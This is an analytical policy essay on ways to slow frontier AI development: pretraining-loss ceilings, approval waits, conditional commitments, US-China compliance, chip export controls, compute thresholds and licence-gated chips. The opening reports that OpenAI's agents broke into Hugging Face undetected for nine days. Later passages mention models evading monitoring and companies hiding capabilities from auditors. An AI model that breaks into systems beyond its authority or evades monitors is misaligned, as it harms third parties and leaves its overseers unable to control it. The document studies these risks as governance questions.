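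An incident hotline doesn't delay anyone's model, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't discover that they were responsible until nine days after the break-in began. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have spent those nine days deciding how to respond to what looked like an American attack.

### What would a common ceiling measure?

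A capability ceiling requires a measure that inspectors can apply to every company. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI progress comes mainly from training models to compress, or equivalently predict, a very large body of data, so developers should track how well their models do this.

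The model reads a text it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability p to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. Lower values of both are better. A loss of 0.7 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

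The keyholders would have to work fast. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, loss would take 11 months to fall from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new rate, it would take about seven weeks, which would give five keyholders little time to judge whether a new kind of monitor works.

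The acceleration may not be quite that large. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI admits there is little of it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which mentions his suspicion, doubts it.

#### Comparing one company with another

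The published figures can't serve as a common limit as they stand, because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same text, each with a total loss of 910. The first splits the text into 1,300 tokens, for a loss of 0.70 per token, and the second into 1,800, for a loss of 0.51. A limit of 0.68 would stop the second model but let the first continue.

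Dividing the total by the number of characters solves this, since both models then score 0.15. Every company would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of its training data. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside group could fairly easily make such a test.

#### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomed the proposal in a reply on 4 December, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) sets them out with figures.

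The most serious problem with a limit on loss, mentioned earlier, is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

OpenAI's history supports this objection. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go far below GPT-4's loss, they could still have built nearly every reasoning model of the next three years.

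Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any test text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but catching subtler ones would require someone competent to read the training code and data, and perhaps to retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It may sometimes be unclear whether a company is cheating, for example if it starts training models to predict several tokens at once.

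The third drawback is that if a rule limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds, citing Anthropic's reply, that developers could also use the time to find better ways of training.

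Those unused discoveries would make the ceiling harder to keep in place. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a developer that broke the ceiling after six months could train as if it had almost two and a half times as much computing power, and after a year as if it had six times as much. The longer the others complied, the more it would gain by cheating. A rival outside the agreement could also get the discoveries through leaks or theft. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress in training methods too, though they support a limit on loss alone, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki did not say who that would be.

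Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but companies that now tune their models to do well on tests would want them to do badly under a ceiling. Kaplan thinks Amodei's proposed wait could work alongside these measures. The wait is less vulnerable to this problem because every significantly better model would have to wait, whatever its score, though a company could still dispute whether a model was significantly better.

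### Promises that depend on others joining

A developer that is afraid to slow down alone can promise to do so once its rivals have made the same promise. Anthropic makes a version of this promise in its safety policy, under which it will match its competitors' protections if all of them can make a strong case for safety. A company has little reason to refuse such a promise, because it doesn't have to slow down until the others join, but the promise also has no effect until then.

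Much depends on how many others must join before the rule takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 still isn't in force, because 44 listed countries must all ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, needed only 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it covered. It took effect in 1989, less than two years after its adoption, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

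AI developers would face the same choice. Suppose each of five developers is 90% likely to accept a three-month wait if enough others do. If all five must join, the agreement has a 59% chance of taking effect. If four are enough, the chance rises to 92%, but a fifth developer that stays out has a 38% chance of winning the race. The other four would then have about a 16% chance each, compared with 20% if all five joined and 7% for a developer that waited alone. A trade penalty like the Montreal Protocol's could make staying out less attractive.

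None of the five will wait unless it can check that the others are waiting too. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators could see when a developer finished training a model and when its researchers began to use it. The White House Accord provides for an outside auditor, but as Mascellino describes it, the auditor reports to the company's board, which doesn't help a rival decide whether to keep waiting.

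The evaluators don't need to catch every violation immediately. If they have a 30% chance each month of finding a model that a company is secretly using, they will find it within three months about two-thirds of the time, before the company has gained much more than the time it would have spent waiting for approval. False alarms may be the bigger danger. If evaluators check five companies every month and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, there is a 45% chance of at least one false report within a year. An agreement that ended at the first reported violation would probably not last long, so companies would need time to dispute a report before any of them was free to stop waiting for approval.

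### Would China keep an agreement?

Skeptics argue that none of this would work between the United States and China. An American regulator can punish an American company, but no regulator can punish either government. Each government would also have to police companies that it wants to succeed. The best open-weight Chinese model is only about three months behind the best closed American one on sale, so China would not have to cheat for long to catch up. Foreigners might detect the large data center needed for a huge training run, but they would struggle to tell a small team improving its algorithms from any other office workers.

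Amodei accepts much of this. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to pursue cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic has similarly argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their task is largely to avoid squandering their advantage. A Chinese official who read both essays could reasonably suspect the plan was to make the American lead permanent.

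That would depend on the form of the rule. Making everyone wait the same length of time would preserve the American lead, and slowing everyone by the same proportion would lengthen it. A ceiling on capabilities would let China catch up. China therefore has more reason than the United States to accept a ceiling, and each can present the rule that suits it as the safer one. They might agree more easily on ceilings for abilities that neither wants any model to have, such as evading human control, because there is little advantage in developing those first.

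The suspicion is mutual. The accord would do little to reassure Chinese officials that American developers will wait, because it is voluntary and doesn't require developers to wait for anything.

However, an agreement doesn't need perfect compliance to reduce the disadvantage. Suppose approvals slow American developers to 80% of their former speed. If China ignores the agreement, a three-month American lead lasts 15 months. If China cheats half the time and so slows to 90%, the lead lasts 30 months. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers the skeptics that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Without those other ways, the precautions in this example would eliminate the lead in 15 months if China ignored the agreement.

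## Can limits on chips and computing power hold rivals back?

Limits on chips can slow a rival that would never accept an approval rule, but American controls have so far delayed Chinese developers less than the gap in computing power suggests. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power should need about 15 months to match the leader's present model. But in December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind, partly because Chinese developers have found other ways to get chips and have learned from American models.

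Compute governance means controlling AI development through the chips and data centers it needs. It is practical because computing power is hard to hide or copy. A researcher can carry a new training method to another company in her head, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over any of these companies can restrict supply, and inspectors can count the chips already delivered.

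If restrictions add six months to a leader's lead, the leader can spend six more months in total on approvals and still be as far ahead as it was before the restrictions.

### What a tenth of the computing power means

Suppose the leader trains with R times as much computing power as its rival, both always have equally good algorithms, and those algorithms become g times as efficient each year. The rival can match the leader's present model once better algorithms have made up for its missing chips. This takes

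12 × ln R / ln g months.

With R at 10 and g at 6, the yearly gain estimated by Ho and colleagues, the answer is 15.4 months. Here are the results for other values:

| Leader's advantage in computing | Algorithms improve 6-fold a year | 9-fold | 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 11 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 13 months | 9 months |
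| 25 times | 22 months | 18 months | 13 months |

The last column is close to the pace implied by METR's lower estimate for Anthropic. Faster progress in algorithms shortens the delay from a chip shortage.

The rival catches up sooner if it also gets more chips. If its computing power triples every year, the 15 months shrink to under ten. It catches up later if it has to discover its own algorithms, because it also needs chips for experiments. Under the formula Tadepalli used, a developer with as much research labor as the leader but a tenth of the computing power improves its software at about 35% of the leader's speed, so it would fall almost eight months further behind every year.

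### Why the measured gap is smaller

With sixfold yearly gains, the formula predicts that a rival with 64% of the leader's computing power will lag by three months. If Chinese developers really have a tenth of the leader's computing power and lag by three months, something else is making up for a factor of about six. If they lag by eight months, as CAISI estimates, there is still a factor of three to explain.

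A tenfold difference between two countries' chips need not mean a tenfold difference in the computing used to train a single model. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Anthropic's recent disclosure about its training runs, discussed below, suggests that training its models took less computing than outsiders had assumed.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, also plays a part. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation of their models, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is some of the best evidence that distillation mattered, since blocking it seems to have delayed a particular model.

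Smuggling also helps China get chips. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, those servers held more than 60,000 chips. In about seven weeks, that many Nvidia H100s running together at 40% of their top speed could carry out 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a leading model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

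Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Anthropic argued that, until recently, export law did not prevent this because it covered chip sales but not remote access.

Finally, a shortage encourages efficient design. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, and the company says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times as large. However, American developers can copy a published design, so such advances narrow the gap only until they do.

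Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. This matters for policy because if rivals closed the gap through distillation, tighter chip controls would do little to reopen it.

### The controls since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower chips that stayed just inside the limits, and a year later the Commerce Department tightened the limits. Since November 2023, subsidiaries outside China have also needed a license to receive the chips if their parent company is headquartered in China. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, had to reaffirm this requirement in May 2026 after a policy change left it in doubt.

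That change concerned the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, under which the outgoing Biden administration would have required export licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it went further and set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to American customers and require buyers to screen out unauthorized remote users. Under this cap, China's supply of a given chip could be well above a tenth of America's, but the cap applies only to older products such as Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips.

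The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with rented chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad when their owner starts using them this way. Data centers that were serving such customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or face future restrictions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

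"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H200s would need more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore stops a Chinese company from renting enough chips at one site to train a leading model today. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, by late 2028 a developer could use the same 760 chips to train a model as good as today's leading ones in three and a half months.

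The rule counts linked data centers as one, but a Chinese company could still rent several hundred chips at each of many separate sites, which would be useful for experiments and for serving customers. The rule also adds license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for users whose parent company is American.

Congress may soon go further. On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them:

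- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them. Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

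U.S. enforcement of chip limits has been uneven. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that federal investigators are looking into illegally rerouted chips and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian companies. But documents show that the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies.

### What losing rented chips would cost

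Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times. The new restrictions could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Unnamed sources are a weak basis for exact numbers, especially since both companies might gain from persuading Washington that the rule is hurting them too much, or from giving investors a reason why a model is late.

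The effect of doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases depends on how advanced each new model is. If the yearly models were as advanced as the half-yearly ones would have been by the same date, customers would mainly wait longer between improvements. If each model were two months behind on release day, for example, its lag would average five months with releases every six months and eight months with yearly releases. But if each of the same models took a year to finish instead of six months, Moonshot would be working at half speed and would fall another six months behind each year.

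The formula gives a similar range. A developer now three months behind would be about eight months behind if it lost half its computing power, and ten months behind if it lost two-thirds. Ahmed (2026) gives a figure of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

In the earlier example, a one-month wait for each new model let a rival close a three-month gap in 15 months. At that rate, an American developer that needs approvals would take almost four years to lose a nine-month lead.

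The leader may also gain chips, since American developers can rent any capacity that Chinese developers give up. Asian data centers have begun to look for American clients to replace Chinese demand, and the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, though some of that drop may have other causes.

A developer can also give up part of its advantage, for example by accepting Larsen and Dean's proposal to limit work on new capabilities to 15% of its computing power, with an auditor checking compliance. In their sample disclosure, capabilities research uses 64% before any reduction. If a leader with ten times its rival's computing power accepted the limit and the rival kept using 64%, the leader's advantage in research computing would fall from 10 times to 2.3 times. By the formula, the smaller advantage is worth about six months instead of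 15.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

The most detailed argument for tighter controls is a paper Anthropic published on 14 May 2026. It describes two scenarios for 2028, when Anthropic expects AI to be transforming the economy and the military balance.

In the first future, the United States has closed the loopholes for smuggled and rented chips, restricted chipmaking equipment and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. If an American company releases a model with a large new ability in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second future, the United States has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

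The 12-to-24-month figure is arithmetically plausible. At sixfold yearly gains, it corresponds to having 6 to 36 times as much computing power. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions, which would be a lead of 16 months. But that lead depends on tighter controls working against smugglers and distillers who have evaded the present ones. If a Chinese developer with an eleventh of the computing power could double its effective computing power by distillation, the lead would be under a year.

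If the leader were 12 to 24 months ahead, even the 50 days that five keyholders took in sequence would use up only a small part of its lead. If approvals slowed the leader to 80% of its old speed, rivals would need five to ten years to catch up.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls. It doesn't sell Claude in China, so the controls don't lose it any customers there, and they would slow some of its cheapest competitors in other markets and leave more chips for American buyers. Nvidia has the opposite interest. It made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, and Senator Jim Banks says it spent $5 million lobbying against his chip bill last year. Chinese executives' complaints about the chip shortage give Anthropic's case some independent support. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American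 chips "huge, really huge".

Anthropic has also changed its emphasis. The May paper argues that most gains in AI ability have historically come from using more computing power. On 4 December, Kaplan wrote for the company that better algorithms have been the main source of gains in recent years. Both statements can be true because they cover different periods, but if the second is right, a chip advantage is less decisive unless it also leads to better algorithms. Anthropic argues that it does, because a company with more chips can run more experiments.

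### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

Opponents of the controls argue that they will eventually create the competitor they were meant to prevent. Chipmakers improve by making and selling chips. As long as Chinese developers can buy from Nvidia, few of them want a slower Huawei chip with less mature software. A ban gives Huawei a guaranteed market, money for research, and thousands of engineers who have to make its chips work. Once Huawei is competitive, Washington can no longer use the supply of chips to influence China.

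Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, through programs such as Made in China 2025, so it would have pursued independence in chipmaking anyway. That effort has had modest results so far. An analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China still can't make high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, in large quantities, and it has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

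Those percentages show that Huawei is falling behind Nvidia, but its output could still be growing. If Nvidia's output triples in 2027, Huawei can raise its own by half and still drop from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's. Nvidia also supplies the whole world, and Huawei is not China's only chipmaker. Still, the figures establish that Chinese chips can't replace American ones soon.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Suppose controls were tightened in December 2026. Without the tighter controls, China would have a fifth of the leader's present computing power, doubling every year. With them, it would have a tenth, but this would triple every year because Chinese chipmakers would have more customers. The tighter controls would then leave China with less computing power for about 20 months, until late summer 2028, and with more after that. Someone who expects the decisive period to come before then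 should favor the controls even if they accept most of the opposing case. If the controls helped China's chip industry less, so that its supply grew 2.2-fold a year instead of tripling, they would not backfire until 2034.

The case against export controls is weakest for the machines that make chips. Selling China fewer Nvidia chips creates demand for Huawei's, but denying Huawei the machines limits how much of that demand it can meet. The MATCH Act could therefore matter more in the long run than the ban on Blackwell sales. During negotiations, its sponsors replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

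### Compute thresholds

Governments also use computing power to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Such thresholds are attractive because developers know before training whether they will cross them.

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations, and many took considerably less, counting reinforcement learning. An approval rule that started at the higher threshold, 10²⁶, would have missed most of the year's models from one of the two leading companies. The European threshold may well have caught many of them, but it will catch less as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each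 year, a developer can match a 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ operations after 15 months, which is also how long a rival with a tenth of the chips needs to catch up.

*backslashN's Shortform*, a note on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), calls the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on checking computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would have countries publish their algorithmic discoveries, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to use those discoveries dangerously. If smaller clusters are enough, more of them could escape inspection.

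In a reply to that note, Vladimir Nesov notes that Kaplan wrote of "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, such as Fable and Mythos, may have taken more than 10²⁶. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about three times that much, and that with methods discovered since, it would now take about 10²⁶. If he is right, a threshold a little below 10²⁶ would still cover anyone building such a model now, though probably not for long.

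Thresholds work better when applied to companies than to single models. A developer that trains its model with little computing power still needs chips for experiments and for running the finished system, particularly if it runs many copies, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident. A rule could cover every developer with more than a certain number of chips and require approval for all its significant models, however little computing power each one took. Kaplan still describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

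### Chips that need a license to run

Engineers have proposed chips that stop working, or slow down sharply, unless someone regularly renews a digital license. Each chip would have a secure part that stores its serial number and a public key. The license would be a message that names the chip and an expiry date, signed with the matching private key. The chip would check the signature and run until the license expires. A smuggled chip would become useless within weeks because nobody would renew its license.

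Several parties could share this power. The simplest way is to store five public keys in the chip and have it accept any license with three valid signatures. Another way is to split one private key among the parties. For a 3-of-5 rule, a designer can choose a curve y = s + ax + bx², where s is the key, and give each keyholder one point on it. Any three points determine the curve and therefore s, but two points are consistent with every possible key. Cryptographers have also developed methods that let three keyholders sign without assembling the key in one place.

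The quorum matters even more here than it does for releases, because a chip stops working if too few keyholders renew its license, even if they simply failed to respond. Suppose licenses last a month and each of five keyholders independently fails to renew 5% of the time. The chips would stop between two and three times a year if all five must sign, but only about once in 70 years if any three are enough.

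A chip license is better suited to stopping all work on a chip than to approving individual models. It applies to everything the chip does, so keyholders blocking a dangerous training run might also shut down a hospital's chatbot on the same machines, and they would stop the developer from training a correction. To approve one model and refuse another, the keyholders would need chips that can prove which program they are running. Such chips are considerably harder to build and to secure against an owner who can take them apart.

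The licensing system would not cover existing chips. If the world's supply of AI computing power doubles every year, unlicensed chips would still make up half of it one year after licensing begins and an eighth after three years. That would be enough to matter if training kept needing less computing power.

The Chip Security Act does not go this far. Within a year of becoming law, the version a House committee passed in March would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion (Rehman, 2026). This could be a feature of the chip or its software, or periodic audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence.

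Another option is to check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in southern Malaysia can take a few milliseconds, while one to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26. This would reveal a smuggled chip, but not a Chinese customer using a chip in Malaysia over the internet. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its processors for American audits, so some monitoring may begin before the law requires it.

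China has reason to avoid a chip that Washington can switch off, and the two governments could not easily share the keys. If renewal required both signatures, either government could shut down the other's data centers, but if it required only one, neither could block renewal alone. If each country held two of five keys and renewal took three, the holder of the fifth would decide whenever the two disagreed, so both would have to trust that holder a great deal.

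### Controls and cooperation

Binding rivals to the same approval rule and holding back those that refuse are the two answers to the competitiveness objection, but they interfere with each other. A country that has been denied chips for four years may doubt that a common rule is meant to protect it too.

In July 2026, China denounced the plan to put the chip measures in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Later that month, *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported that the country was considering tighter export controls of its own on AI and chip technology. China still agreed in September to the incident channel and dialogue described earlier, so controls and talks can coexist. But the talks required very little of China, and the new rule on rented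 chips came less than two months after that agreement.

Anthropic argues that talks on safety go best when the United States is far ahead, because the lead gives it influence over China and because companies and governments in a close race are afraid to take precautions. Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports the second point. If controls stretched the six-month lead in the earlier example to nine months and raised hostility from 0.8 to its maximum of 1, the leader's safety would still rise from 62.5% to 75%. However, the model doesn't include agreements between the two sides, so it can't show whether controls make an agreement harder to reach.

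The early history of nuclear weapons is less encouraging. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Much else had changed by then, but the Soviet Union had good reason in 1946 to fear that an agreement would keep it behind.

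Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese compliance with a common rule. The offer would be most valuable while Chinese developers still depend on American chips. It would also have to be credible, and the defense bill would make that harder, because the president could not lift an 18-month ban written into law and Congress could block other licenses. Domestic politics adds to the difficulty. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats publicly pressed Trump over his dealings with China's leader, Xi Jinping, when the two met in September.

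A common rule would also need inspectors who could count the chips on both sides. Chips in a Malaysian data center are fairly easy to count, because the operator depends on American suppliers and has to keep records of its customers. Smuggled chips and Huawei chips inside China are much harder to count. If the November rule pushes Chinese developers away from data centers like the Malaysian one and toward smuggled or Huawei chips, it may slow them down now and leave inspectors under a later agreement without a reliable count of their chips.
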